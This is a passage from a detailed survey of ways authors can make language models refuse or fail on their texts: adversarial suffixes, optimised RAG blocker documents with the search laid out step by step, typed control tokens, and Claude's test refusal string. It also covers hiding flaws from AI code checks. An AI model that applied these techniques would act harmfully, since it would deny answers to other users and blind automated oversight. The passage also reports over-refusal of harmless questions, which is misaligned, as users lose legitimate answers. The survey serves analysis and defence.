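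The score is lenient in other ways. It treats the chance of guessing an open attribute such as age or country as zero, although a profiler who always named the most common value would sometimes be right. Always choosing the most common income bracket would probably also beat a random choice. The score also assumes that the profiler gives up on the model after one refusal instead of sampling again or changing the prompt.

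### The companion rewriting method

Yan and colleagues combine the suffix with TRACE, a method that rewrites the post to remove clues about its author. TRACE builds on an earlier procedure by Staab's group, in which two models take turns, one guessing the author's attributes and the other editing out whatever revealed them. *GRASP* (2026) also starts from this procedure.

To help the editing model, TRACE adds a list of the words that received the most attention inside Llama-2-7B when it processed a question about the attribute, and a step-by-step explanation of how a model could reach the guess. The process runs for up to five rounds. In one example, "a bloke in Montreal" became "a person in a city", and the model's guess changed from male to female.

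The paper's headline result, a fall in accuracy from around 50% to below 5%, comes from using both methods together, but most of the reduction is due to the suffix. On Llama-2-7B, TRACE alone reduced accuracy from 53.71% to 20.19% when GPT-4o did the rewriting, the suffix alone reduced it to 1.71%, and both together to 1.52%. TRACE made more difference on the distilled DeepSeek model, where adding it to the suffix reduced accuracy from 6.48% to 2.86%.

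Rewriting also loses some of the content, whereas the text with the suffix keeps a semantic similarity score of about 98%. But TRACE works without access to the profiler's model. Yan and colleagues report only rewriting results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because RPS needs token probabilities from the target model. With GPT-4o as both the rewriter and the profiler's model, TRACE reduced the profiler's accuracy from 71.24% to 26.67%.

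RPS could run on a commercial model if the service returned the probabilities of the relevant tokens. An author can also optimise a suffix on an open-weight model and try it on the commercial one. Yan and colleagues reused suffixes on other open-weight models.

### Changing the profiling prompt

An author can't know how a profiler will word the request. Yan and colleagues therefore tested the suffixes on the three Llama models using 100 profiling prompts, written by GPT-4, that varied in structure, style and target attributes. They measured how often the models refused outright, how often they began with a refusal but might still have guessed, and how often they guessed correctly. They conclude that the suffixes generalise strongly across prompts.

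The second measure matters because the search checks only the opening words. A language model wrote all the prompts, and they all set the same task, as with Silent Guardian's list of rewriting requests.

Newer profiling systems split that task up. GraphProfiler first has a model extract people, places and other clues from each post separately, then uses the collected clues to ask about the author's attributes. The agent that Lermen and colleagues built starts from a summary of the user's posts. In both systems, the model that reads the suffix is asked to extract or summarise rather than to play the guessing game that RPS optimises for.

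If the profiler reads posts separately, a suffix that causes a refusal protects only the post that contains it. Khan and colleagues found that predictions about real Reddit users typically cited only about 3% of the user's posts, so an author might not need to protect every post, but would have to know which ones the profiler would use.

### Qwen2.5 and the switch to wrong answers

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Alibaba, posed a practical problem. Yan and colleagues report that models like it, which follow instructions very closely, may begin with a refusal and then give the requested guess anyway.

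RPS works best on Llama models and less well on the distilled DeepSeek model, which is based on a Qwen model. Differences in training may explain this. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found that Llama models often refuse harmless requests, while Qwen and DeepSeek models are more willing to comply with harmful ones. These tendencies were stable across generations and sizes.

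For Qwen2.5, Yan and colleagues stopped trying to cause refusals and instead searched for a suffix that causes a wrong answer, a variant they call Misattribute-Oriented Perturbation Search (MPS). The author chooses a false value, such as "Female" for a man, and the search maximises the log-probability of that value where the guess appears in the model's output. The search uses the same random replacements as before, for up to 500 rounds. Since the prompt requires reasoning before the guess, each test probably needs much more output than the two tokens in RPS.

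On the synthetic comments, MPS alone reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy from 57.52% to 10.29%. Adding TRACE, with GPT-4o as the rewriter, lowered it to 4.38%. In the printed example, a man from Montreal describes a canoeing trip with his "buddies". The model lists several signs that the author is male, but then describes the overall tone as less traditionally masculine and answers "Female".

One advantage of a wrong answer over a refusal is that the profiler may not notice anything unusual and so has no reason to try again. But the model still processes the text, and when an attribute has only two options, a wrong answer can reveal the right one. For example, a profiler who recognises the suffix and knows that it reverses the model's answer about gender can reverse it back.

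## Documents that make a retrieval system refuse to answer

RPS needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens, which a commercial service may not return. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) uses only the text of the answers to create "blocker documents", which make a question-answering system decline to answer one chosen question.

The systems Shafran and colleagues attacked use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a collection, such as company files or web pages. An embedding model first turns every document into a list of numbers. When a user asks a question, the system converts it in the same way, picks the documents (often five) with the most similar numbers and puts them in the language model's prompt. In their prompt, Shafran and colleagues also instructed the model to decline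 by replying "I don't know" if the passages don't contain enough information.

### The two parts of a blocker

A blocker has one part designed to get the system to retrieve it and another designed to make the model decline to answer, even if the other four retrieved passages contain the answer.

To get retrieved, a blocker document includes a word-for-word copy of its target question, which makes the document very similar to that question. The system retrieved over 97% of the blocker documents for their target questions and none for any other question in the test.

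The part that causes the refusal aims at one of three replies: that the model lacks information, that an answer could be harmful, or that an answer would be false or misleading. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of writing it:

- **An explicit instruction.** The text tells the model to ignore all other context and respond only with the chosen refusal.
- **Text composed by another model.** GPT-4-Turbo writes about 30 words intended to lead to the refusal, with up to ten attempts. For a question about where the film *Daddy's Home 2* was shot, it wrote that "specific details are elusive".
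- **Query-only optimisation.** A search changes tokens in the document and keeps the changes that bring the system's answer closer to the refusal.

### The search, step by step

The search starts with the copied question followed by 50 exclamation marks. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The software picks one of the 50 positions at random.
2. It makes 32 copies of the document and puts a random token at that position in each. Tokens that are common in Wikipedia text come up more often, but the search leaves out the 100 most common ones, such as "the", because they rarely help.
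3. It places each version in the collection in turn, asks the question and records the answer.
4. It scores each version by the semantic similarity between its answer and the target refusal, using an embedding model from OpenAI.
5. The version with the highest score goes into the next round. The unchanged document also competes.

The search stops when an answer contains "I don't know", when 100 rounds pass without a change, or after 1,000 rounds. On average, it took 160 rounds and over 5,000 questions to the system. Each blocker took about 21 minutes with the 7-billion-parameter models and two NVIDIA A40 processors.

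When a search has only text to work from, it is usually hard to tell whether a small change helped. The score reduces this problem because an answer can become more like a refusal before it is one, for example by adding that the passages give few details. The search can then keep the version of the document that produced that answer and build on it.

The score is still a rough guide. When a blocker made Llama-2-7B refuse a question about how many seasons the series *Goliath* has, the long refusal had a similarity of 0.34 to the target refusal and 0.78 to the normal answer. Shafran and colleagues therefore counted successes by using GPT-4-Turbo to judge whether each reply answered the question, and by checking for the words "I don't know", rather than by similarity. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments matched a human reader's on over 90% of the replies they checked by hand.

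The search also leaves most of its starting text unchanged. In a test on three models, an average blocker still had about 39 of its 50 original exclamation marks (78%).

### How often the blockers worked

The main tests used six open-weight models and 100 questions from each of two collections: Natural Questions, with 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and MS-MARCO, with 8.8 million web documents. Shafran and colleagues left out questions that the system failed to answer even without a blocker. The table shows how often each kind of blocker stopped the system from answering on Natural Questions, when the target response was "I don't know" and the embedding model was Contriever.

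| Model | Explicit instruction | Composed by GPT-4-Turbo | Query-only optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Llama-2-13B | 87% | 47% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 53% | 67% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% | 28% | 45% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86% | 20% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 82% | 29% | 34% |

The optimised blockers stopped between 28% and 73% of the answers across both collections, two embedding models and all three refusals. The explicit instruction stopped more answers in this table, but its success depended more on which refusal it targeted. With Mistral, its success rate fell from 82% to 21% when the target was a refusal on safety grounds. It also works only if the model obeys commands in retrieved text, which developers increasingly train models not to do.

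Some of these refusals need no optimisation. In a smaller test, the question followed by 50 exclamation marks stopped 22% to 24% of Llama-2-7B's answers and none of Vicuna-7B's. After optimisation, the figure for Llama-2-7B was over 60%.

Blockers made for one of the six models stopped at most 19% of answers on another. They stopped at most 13% on larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Shafran and colleagues also ran the search directly against three commercial models, using ten questions for each. It succeeded on three questions with GPT-4o mini, three with Gemini 1.5 Flash and one with GPT-4o.

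Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the optimised blockers are easy to detect. The blockers' average perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, was 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. The two groups' scores barely overlap, so a simple threshold would catch nearly all the blockers.

### Using a blocker to protect a document

An author can run this search without the model's weights, gradients or token probabilities, but the system has to add each new version of the document to its collection before the author can test it. If a web-based system updated its collection once a day, testing 5,000 versions one after another would take nearly 14 years. The author could run the search on a private copy of the system instead, but would need to know which model the real system uses, because blockers transfer poorly between models.

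Each blocker also covers only one wording of one question. When GPT-4-Turbo rephrased the questions, the system usually still retrieved the blockers, but they stopped only 2% to 16% of the answers. An article of several pages can answer dozens of questions, and each would need its own search for a blocker. Adding more blockers for the same question doesn't help either. With three separately optimised blockers, the success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 66% to 46%.

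A blocker also suppresses answers from other people's documents. The system declines the whole question, even if other passages answer it and their authors want people to find them. This makes the technique a denial-of-service attack, as Shafran and colleagues describe it. Their examples include a business owner who hides bad reviews, a person with a criminal record who suppresses news articles about it, and an employee who conceals customer complaints.

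When someone pastes a text protected by Silent Guardian into a chatbot, the edits affect only that person's request, but a blocker affects everyone who asks the question it targets, even people with no interest in the author's document. Silent Guardian's edits and shutdown strings could do the same harm if a retrieval system put the protected text in a prompt with other passages, because the model's output would be empty and the user would get nothing from those passages either.

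If an author only wants to keep a text out of the answers, it is enough that the system doesn't retrieve it, and the system doesn't have to refuse the question. Copying the question into the text works against this aim because it makes retrieval more likely.

### Covering more questions

Shafran and colleagues left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, tried to do this with MutedRAG. Its documents tell the model to forget the earlier details and answer a new question, such as how to build a bomb, which the model's safety training leads it to refuse. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that decline harmless questions even without such an instruction, because the retrieved passages contain harmful material.

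MutedRAG covers several questions with one document by grouping similar questions and using the embedding model's weights to adjust the text for each group. The number of questions each text reaches depends on the collection. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, 785 texts reached 3,724 questions even before this adjustment, nearly five each. On Natural Questions, 1,468 texts reached only 1,452. The simpler version, with one text per question, stopped 79% of GPT-4's answers on HotpotQA but only 25% on both Natural Questions and a third collection.

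Two other methods, BadRAG and Phantom, try to block every question that contains a chosen word, such as a company's name. This would suit an author better than blocking one exact question, but both methods worked poorly when *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested them with GPT-4o mini. On five standard collections, BadRAG caused a refusal for at most 35% of the questions, and Phantom caused none. Both had done better in their developers' own tests.

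In the same benchmark, Shafran's three kinds of blocker succeeded on 59% to 87% of the Natural Questions test, but on only 1% to 5% after the researchers added more texts with the correct answer. A blocker is therefore most likely to work when few other documents answer the question, which is also when users have the fewest other sources. The high rates may overstate what a single document can do, since the benchmark's retrieval scores suggest that planted texts often filled most of the five places in the prompt.

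### Blockers in natural language

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabooRAG, a method for writing blockers in ordinary prose, with no commands to the model. GPT-5.2 writes a document that presents the answer as restricted, for example by describing a court's protective order. TabooRAG tests the document on a private retrieval system with a different model, and GPT-5.2 revises it until that model refuses. The search never queries the target system and needs about nine model calls per question, compared with 3,913 for Shafran's search in the same tests.

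The table shows how often three methods stopped GPT-5.2 from answering.

| Method | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafran's query-only optimisation | 21.5% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| MutedRAG | 5.6% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| TabooRAG | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |

TabooRAG's documents also have about the same perplexity as ordinary text, but they depend on invented facts. In a test on Natural Questions with a plausibility filter, leaving out the made-up files, events and dates lowered the success rate from 75% to 11%. An author who used this method would have to publish false claims that human readers could also believe, and each document would still cover only one question.

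An attack may also work without causing outright refusals. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEJA, which makes a system give fluent answers that avoid the point, for example by reporting that the sources conflict. One language model repeatedly rewrites the document, while another rates the usefulness of each resulting answer from 1 to 5. The search aims for a 3, which means a fluent but uninformative answer, while open refusals score below 2. DEJA made 80% to 98% of answers uninformative on Llama 2 and Mistral models, and 41% to 77% on two newer Qwen models.

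DEJA depends less on the exact wording of a question than Shafran's blockers do. In one test on Natural Questions, rephrasing the questions lowered its success rate only from 97% to 91%, and a document made for one question often spoiled the answers to three to five related ones. Users may not notice the interference, since a vague answer looks like the result of a gap in the collection.

*Confundo* (2026) comes closest to an author's purpose. It demonstrates protecting web pages by adding text to their HTML that visitors don't see. A retrieval system that uses such a page without permission fails to give correct answers. The method aims to cause wrong answers rather than refusals. Wrong answers could do more harm to the system's users, who would know to look elsewhere if it refused.

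## Reserved strings: Claude's test refusal string and the literal end token

Developers of open-weight models publish the written form of the end token. Typing it into a document doesn't stop the model, because the token stops the model only when it appears in the output. It can have other effects, depending on how the software turns the document into tokens.

### How software handles typed control tokens

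Ideally, only the operator's chat template could produce control tokens, and the same characters in a message or a pasted document would become ordinary tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Alibaba's model Qwen3. The twelve characters that spell its message-opening marker can reach the model as one control token or as six ordinary tokens. The server's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, determines which, and the text looks the same in the server's logs either way.

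By default, most tokenizers don't separate typed control strings from real control tokens. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited the tokenizers of 256 popular open-weight chat models, and every one turned control strings in a user's message into real control tokens. A commonly recommended setting still left 56.6% of them exposed. That setting covers only the tokens that a model's files label as special, and most of the tokens it missed were markers for tool calls and reasoning. It probably neutralises most typed end tokens.

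Even a real end-of-message token in the input doesn't stop the model from replying, because the template still prompts it to reply after the document. Yang and colleagues put forged messages containing real control tokens into texts given to five models. The models kept writing and followed the forged instruction 99.9% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the same instruction without markers. Most of this increase came from the markers' characters, since the rate was still 92.8% when they were encoded as ordinary tokens. Real control tokens had a larger effect when Zhan and colleagues tested instructions hidden in the results of an AI agent's tools. Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens lowered the success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families.

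### When the model copies the token

A typed end token can still cut an answer short if the model copies it into its output. Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby*, came across this while using GPT-4 to write code. The model seemed to ignore its end-of-document token when a user typed it, so Carlini typed the token with extra spaces and asked the model to remove them. After GPT-4 wrote the token, it began writing unrelated text about obesity. Carlini guessed that the chat software stopped only at a different token, which marks the end of a message, so the model treated its document as finished and started another one.

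*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which players wrote prompts to guard GPT-3.5 Turbo against other players' attacks. Some players discovered that asking the model to output its end-of-message string often made OpenAI's service return an error partway through the answer. They could use this to keep opponents from submitting an attack. OpenAI's interface should not have let users enter that token.

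Newer models still have trouble copying their own control strings. When Yang and colleagues asked five models to reproduce a block of text containing these strings, only 6.8% of the copies were correct. Copying one of the strings can mean producing the token that ends the reply. The share of correct copies rose to 74% with a tokenizer that never turns message text into control tokens.

A typed end token would give an author only narrow protection. It might interrupt a word-for-word copy of the document, and perhaps a translation, but a summary or paraphrase would not need to include it.

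### Software that rejects or crashes on the document

OpenAI's tokenizer tiktoken raises an error by default when a document contains a control string, according to a copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork. Developers can turn off this check so that the tokenizer treats the string as ordinary text. If they leave it on and their application doesn't handle the error, the model never receives the document.

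A user named krzysztop ran into a similar check by accident, as described in *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of the software company Sourcegraph. krzysztop wanted a coding assistant to read files that taught how language models work and contained control tokens. The assistant rejected the files, and a reply explained that this was a deliberate guardrail against prompt injection (text that tries to override the user's instructions).

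*Token Injection* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025), presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference, showed that typed control tokens for images and video could crash several widely used programs for running models. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the developers of the open-source program vLLM had fixed the fault by the time of the talk. A crash like this is no use for protecting a document, because it can also cut off everyone else using the same server.

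### Claude's test refusal string

For several months, anyone could stop one commercial model by typing a fixed string. Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's service has used classifiers, programs that check for policy violations, to cut off a reply while Claude is writing it. The service then labels the reply a refusal. In 2025 it added no explanation, so developers had to write their own message for users. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation offered a string that triggered the refusal, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals without writing a prompt that violated the rules.

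The string also worked when Claude read it in a file or on a web page. By January 2026, site owners were adding it to their pages. The blogger Aphyr, looking for ways to reduce spam written by language models, put it on every page of a blog. When Aphyr asked Claude what was on one of the pages, the chat paused with a notice that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged the chat. In February, cerement (2026) posted the string on another personal site in *of agents and refusals*.

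Aphyr found that the string worked inside an HTML code tag, which marks text as computer code, but Claude seemed to ignore it in the page's header and in ordinary paragraphs. One of Aphyr's readers had already tried the string without a code tag and seen no effect. Aphyr doesn't explain the difference, but the software that fetches pages may be responsible. Such software often drops the header and converts the rest to Markdown, a simple text format in which underscores can mark italics. Some converters put a backslash before each underscore in ordinary text but leave code unchanged, which would alter the string's underscores everywhere except inside code.

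Caching also complicated the tests because Claude often read a stored copy of a page, even when it reported downloading the page again. A newly added string could therefore appear to fail, so Aphyr had to use a new address for each test. For the same reason, Aphyr expected the protection to take a few days to reach the whole blog.

### The string on Wikipedia

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string against an AI agent. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent was built on Claude and had been creating articles, in breach of Wikipedia's rules. An editor posted the string on the agent's talk page, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor tried the same thing about a week later, but it had no effect. An editor checked the public change history of the agent's code and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

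On its own blog, the agent reports that its session ended every time its scheduled software fetched the talk page (clawtom, 2026, *The Refusal String Attack*). Nothing in the logs looked like a crash, and it took twelve hours to find the cause. The operator then made the software replace the string before the text reached Claude, and also had to clear the agent's stored context, which still contained the string from earlier runs.

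That second step was necessary because every later request also fails as long as the string stays in the conversation. Frichette points out in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that if an application saves and replays its conversations, one poisoned entry could disable it until someone removes the entry. Likewise, a reader who asked Claude about a protected page in the middle of a long conversation could be unable to continue that conversation.

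### The risk to automated checks and the string's withdrawal

People could use the string to avoid scrutiny as easily as to protect their writing. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik describes an automated assessment in which Claude reads a submitted document and decides which checks to run. If the document contained the string, even in a footer or a pasted log, the run could end before any check started. Software that didn't recognise the refusal might record the assessment as complete. Olejnik advises treating an assessment stopped this way as incomplete and repeating it by another route.

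Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the behaviour by May 2026. This fits Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* page, which no longer mentioned the string by the middle of that month. Neither source gives a reason, but the risk to automated checks would have been a good one. That risk remains without the string. In June, Schneier (2026) described malware that opens with text apparently meant to trigger an AI scanner's safety refusals, in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*.

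An author can't rely on genuine safety refusals to end processing either. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advised developers to set up automatic retries of refused requests on another Claude model. If the second model answers, the user may never see a refusal.

The string stopped a current commercial model in everyday use, with the operator's own prompts and software in place, which the optimised edits have yet to do. It needed no search and left the author's prose unchanged. The evidence is anecdotal, though, and none of these accounts gives a success rate. The string also worked only on Claude, and only for as long as Anthropic allowed it. A provider can remove a reserved string's effect in one update because it relies on a rule in the service, whereas an optimised edit exploits a model's learned behaviour, which the developer may find hard to change.

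### Markers that a provider honours on purpose

A provider could instead honour a marker that authors put around their text. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, proposes a method called a span veto, which keeps the marked text from influencing how the model processes everything else. The model still answers, but as if it couldn't read the marked text. In one example, a news story gives a boy's exact type of cancer inside the marked text. With the veto on, the model replies that the document mentions a tumour but doesn't specify the type.

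The veto works on attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model assigns weights that add up to 1 to the tokens it can draw on, then uses those weights to average their information. Suppose a token outside the span would give a weight of 0.5 to a marked word and weights of 0.3 and 0.2 to two unmarked words. The veto removes the marked word before the softmax, which computes the weights, so the marked word's weight becomes 0 and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The software does this in every layer, so no information passes from tokens inside the span to tokens outside it. Tokens inside the span can still draw on one another and on earlier text.

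In an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves between tokens only through attention, so it is possible to prove that the veto works. Before the first layer, each unmarked token's numbers depend only on that token. If no unmarked token carries information about the marked words at one layer, none can pick it up at the next, because the veto blocks the only route, and the same holds for every later layer. Replacing the marked text with any other text of the same length in tokens therefore does not change any number computed for the unmarked tokens. Only the span's length and position can still affect the output, and padding every span to a fixed length would hide the length.

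Russinovich checked this on ten open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 120 billion parameters. Some of them also carry information in a running memory, so the software has to recompute that memory as if the marked text were absent. In one test, eight facts appeared only inside marked spans. The unmodified models recovered all eight, and the models with the veto recovered none.

This guarantee is much stronger than anything an optimised edit offers, and the veto avoids one of the harms that blocker documents cause. If a retrieval system put a marked passage next to four unmarked ones, the model could still answer from the other four. But the author can't switch the veto on. Whoever runs the model must recognise the marker, apply the veto to every request, and avoid reusing saved computations from a request in which the marked text was visible, since these would let the information back in.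 Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the veto out.

Authors could at least catch some providers that break such an agreement. Russinovich suggests putting a unique phrase, or canary, inside the marked text. If a provider's model repeats the phrase, the provider isn't applying the veto. A model that never repeats it may still have used the text, so the test can't confirm that a provider is complying.

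A cooperative provider may not need the veto. Russinovich acknowledges that deleting the marked text before it reaches the model is simpler when one trusted program handles all incoming documents. The veto is more useful when the document has to stay intact or when different users may use different parts of it. These arguments are based on the design, since Russinovich did not test the veto in a working service.

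A provider would also have to decide whose markers to honour, because the veto can hide text from automated checks, as Claude's string could. Russinovich planted a security flaw inside a marked span in each of 18 code files. Qwen3-Coder-80B flagged a flaw in all 18 without the veto and in only 8 with it. Some of those 8 may have been guesses, because a model that can't read the marked block sometimes infers a likely flaw from the code around it.

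## What the edits do to the text for human readers

The span veto and Claude's test refusal string leave an author's sentences unchanged, but Silent Guardian edits them, so its usefulness depends on how they read afterwards. Zhao and colleagues measured the change in two ways and printed several edited sentences, but report no test with human readers.

### Edit ratio and similarity score

The first measure is an edit ratio, which is the edit distance between the original and edited texts divided by the length of the original in characters. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

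One protected prompt has "but expressing grat attitude" where the original has "and expressing gratitude". Turning "and" into "but" takes three replacements, and turning "gratitude" into "grat attitude" takes four insertions. The original phrase is 24 characters long, including spaces, so the edit ratio is 7/24, or about 0.29.

The ratio gives every character the same weight, so changing "you" to "You" counts as one edit, as does changing "now" to "not". The ratio can also exceed 1, because insertions add to the distance but not to the length of the original.

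The second measure is the semantic similarity score, which is 1 for identical texts. The table shows both measures for the novel passages on Vicuna after 15 rounds. The figures for LLaMA and Guanaco differ from these by at most 0.03.

| Tokens in passage | Edit ratio | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 80 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 120 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Longer passages score better because the number of edits stays about the same whatever the length. Each of the 15 rounds replaces at most one token. Multiplying the edit ratios by the number of tokens gives 7.6, 7.2 and 7.2. At about four characters per token, each passage has roughly 30 changed characters.

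Zhao and colleagues conclude that the edits are better concealed in longer texts, which is true for a reader who looks at only a few lines. Someone who reads the whole passage will see about as many oddities in 120 tokens as in 40, but further apart. The advantage would also shrink if a much longer document needed more rounds to stop the model.

The chatbot prompts, many of which are very short, changed more than the novel passages. These are the averages for Vicuna.

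| Category | Edit ratio | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Roleplay | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Fermi | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Counterfactual | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Coding | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Math | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Generic | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Mean of the nine categories | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The two measures differ most on math, which has the highest edit ratio but one of the better similarity scores. This could be chance, because there are so few math prompts. It could also be a weakness of the similarity score, since changing one digit in a math problem changes the answer but not the topic.

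On Vicuna, the GBDA baseline had edit ratios from 0.84 to 2.04, so very little of the original wording can have survived, yet its similarity scores were still around 0.50. If a ruined text scores 0.50, a score of 0.73 is slightly less than halfway from a ruined text to an identical one.

PEZ damaged the same prompts about as much as Silent Guardian did, with a mean edit ratio of 0.35 and a mean similarity score of 0.73. But PEZ barely raised the stop probability, so Silent Guardian gives far more protection for a similar amount of damage.

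### Two protected sentences

The averages give little idea of what a reader sees, so the table lists the main changes in two of the printed prompts, each with a stop probability of at least 0.95 on Vicuna. The first three rows come from a request for help with a resignation letter, and the others come from a request for an apology to a customer whose order was late.

| Original | Protected | Effect on a reader |
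|---|---|---|
| Can you | ShouldYou | Odd, but still recognisable as a request |
| and | but | Reads normally, but suggests a contrast |
| gratitude | grat attitude | Broken, but easy to guess |
| Draft | I raft | Turns the instruction into nonsense |
| email | contact | No longer says what kind of message to write |
| who, in | Who, In | Looks like careless typing |
| resolved | revol | Broken and harder to guess |

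The two capitals are harmless, and so are replacements that swap a letter or punctuation mark for one that looks the same but has a different code. Zhao and colleagues report that a significant portion of the replacements were of these two kinds, but they don't give a count. They present this as an advantage of replacing tokens instead of whole words.

Replacing tokens rather than whole words also causes the worst-looking damage. Vicuna's tokenizer probably splits "gratitude" into "grat" and "itude", and the search then replaced "itude" with "attitude". Replacing whole words could still introduce a bad word, but it would not leave part of the old one behind.

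The less conspicuous changes may matter more to an author. A reader who sees "grat attitude" knows that something went wrong and can usually work out the intended word. But changing "and" to "but" in the resignation request implies that expressing gratitude is at odds with leaving on good terms, and a reader would assume that the author wrote it that way.

The average protected prompt probably reads worse than these two. As printed, they have edit ratios of about 0.09 and 0.12, while the average for writing prompts is 0.27. Look-alike characters that don't show up in print might explain part of the difference.

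### Fluent text with a different meaning

An author could try to avoid broken words by changing the source of the candidate replacements. Silent Guardian normally takes them from the tokens with the most similar embeddings. In one variant, Zhao and colleagues instead used BERT, an older language model that predicts a missing word from the words around it.

The edited text often reads more smoothly. In a prompt asking for a film review, "recently released science fiction film" became "newly released action comedy film", which is good English but describes a different film. In the same prompt, a request to discuss the special effects became one to discuss "software engineering". In another prompt, an announcement to customers about a "new software solution" became one to "my staff" about "our current hardware deployment".

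BERT suggests words that fit the sentence, but many words with different meanings fit equally well. "Action comedy" is as natural before "film" as "science fiction" is. Zhao and colleagues say the variant improves fluency without making the search less efficient, but they acknowledge a large gap in meaning and give no scores for the variant. It doesn't always produce fluent text, since the printed examples also contain "announ cy" and "anassurance".

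For protecting a document, fluent errors are worse than clumsy ones. Without the original, a reader could not work out that "action comedy" had replaced "science fiction". If the text were a published review instead of a prompt, the edit would misinform readers about the film.

This is a common problem with word replacement. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined the candidate replacements that such methods use for words in news items. They checked 30 candidates per word against WordNet, a database of English word meanings. The table shows the average number of each kind.

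| Kind of candidate | Similar word embeddings | BERT, with the original word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used in the sentence | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 |

BERT offered a true synonym for only about one word in twelve. Choosing words with similar embeddings worked better, but those embeddings had been adjusted to place synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. Silent Guardian takes its embeddings directly from the target model, without this adjustment.

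Even using a list of real synonyms doesn't solve the problem. Chiang and Lee also looked at an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet. Only about 20% of the 26,600 replacements were synonyms of the original word in the right sense, and about 75% were synonyms of it in a different sense. For instance, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in some sentences, but not in "I highly recommend it".

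One remedy is to measure fluency and meaning separately and require both. TextCloak, from the other group of Zhao and colleagues, does this when it rewrites texts to make them less useful for training. It measures meaning with a similarity score. For fluency, it divides the original text's perplexity by the rewritten text's and caps the result at 1, so a rise in perplexity from 20 to 80 gives a score of 0.25. The rewriting model is trained with a reward that drops if either score falls below a set minimum.

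Chiang and Lee found that replacements can change a text's meaning even when they meet a minimum similarity score, whether the score compares words or sentences.

### A similarity score of 98% with gibberish at the end

Texts with RPS's refusal suffixes have much higher similarity scores than texts edited by Silent Guardian. Yan and colleagues compared each original text with its protected version using Sentence-BERT, a model that turns sentences into numerical representations. They report similarity scores of 98.17% for Llama-2-7B and 98.27% for the distilled DeepSeek model.

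The score is high because all of the author's words are still there, but it barely reflects how the added string looks to a reader. The printed example begins "Name answer(isinstance ScreRew including age" and continues in the same way for about 250 characters. It appears as a fourth comment with its own date, after three ordinary comments about home haircuts, so anyone visiting the author's profile would see it.

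The suffix adds 250 characters to the three comments, which total roughly 900, so its edit ratio is about 0.28. That is higher than the ratio for Silent Guardian's 40-token passages, even though the suffix leaves every original word intact.

Yan and colleagues list the similarity scores in the same column as scores for their rewriting method, TRACE, which got 86.65% with GPT-4o, but the two kinds of score are not comparable. A language model judged whether TRACE's texts kept the meaning, were readable and avoided invented content, while the texts with suffixes did not have to pass a readability test. Most people would probably find a rewritten comment more readable than one followed by fragments of computer code.

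### What readers notice

The largest study of how people perceive this kind of text is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023). The researchers showed 378 adults short reviews of films and services, edited with nine word-replacement methods to fool a classifier. Most earlier tests used ten people or fewer.

Each participant first saw five edited and five unedited reviews in random order, without the originals of the edited ones. They said whether each review was positive or negative, rated its clarity from 1 to 4, and guessed whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, they saw four more edited reviews next to the originals and rated how well the edits preserved the meaning, also from 1 to 4. The table shows results for five of the nine methods.

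| Method | Source of candidates | Clarity | Meaning kept | Sentiment recognised | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | BERT-type model | 2.88 | 1.70 | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | BERT-type model | 2.64 | 1.70 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| BERTAttack | BERT-type model | 2.40 | 2.07 | 71.1% | 63.9% |
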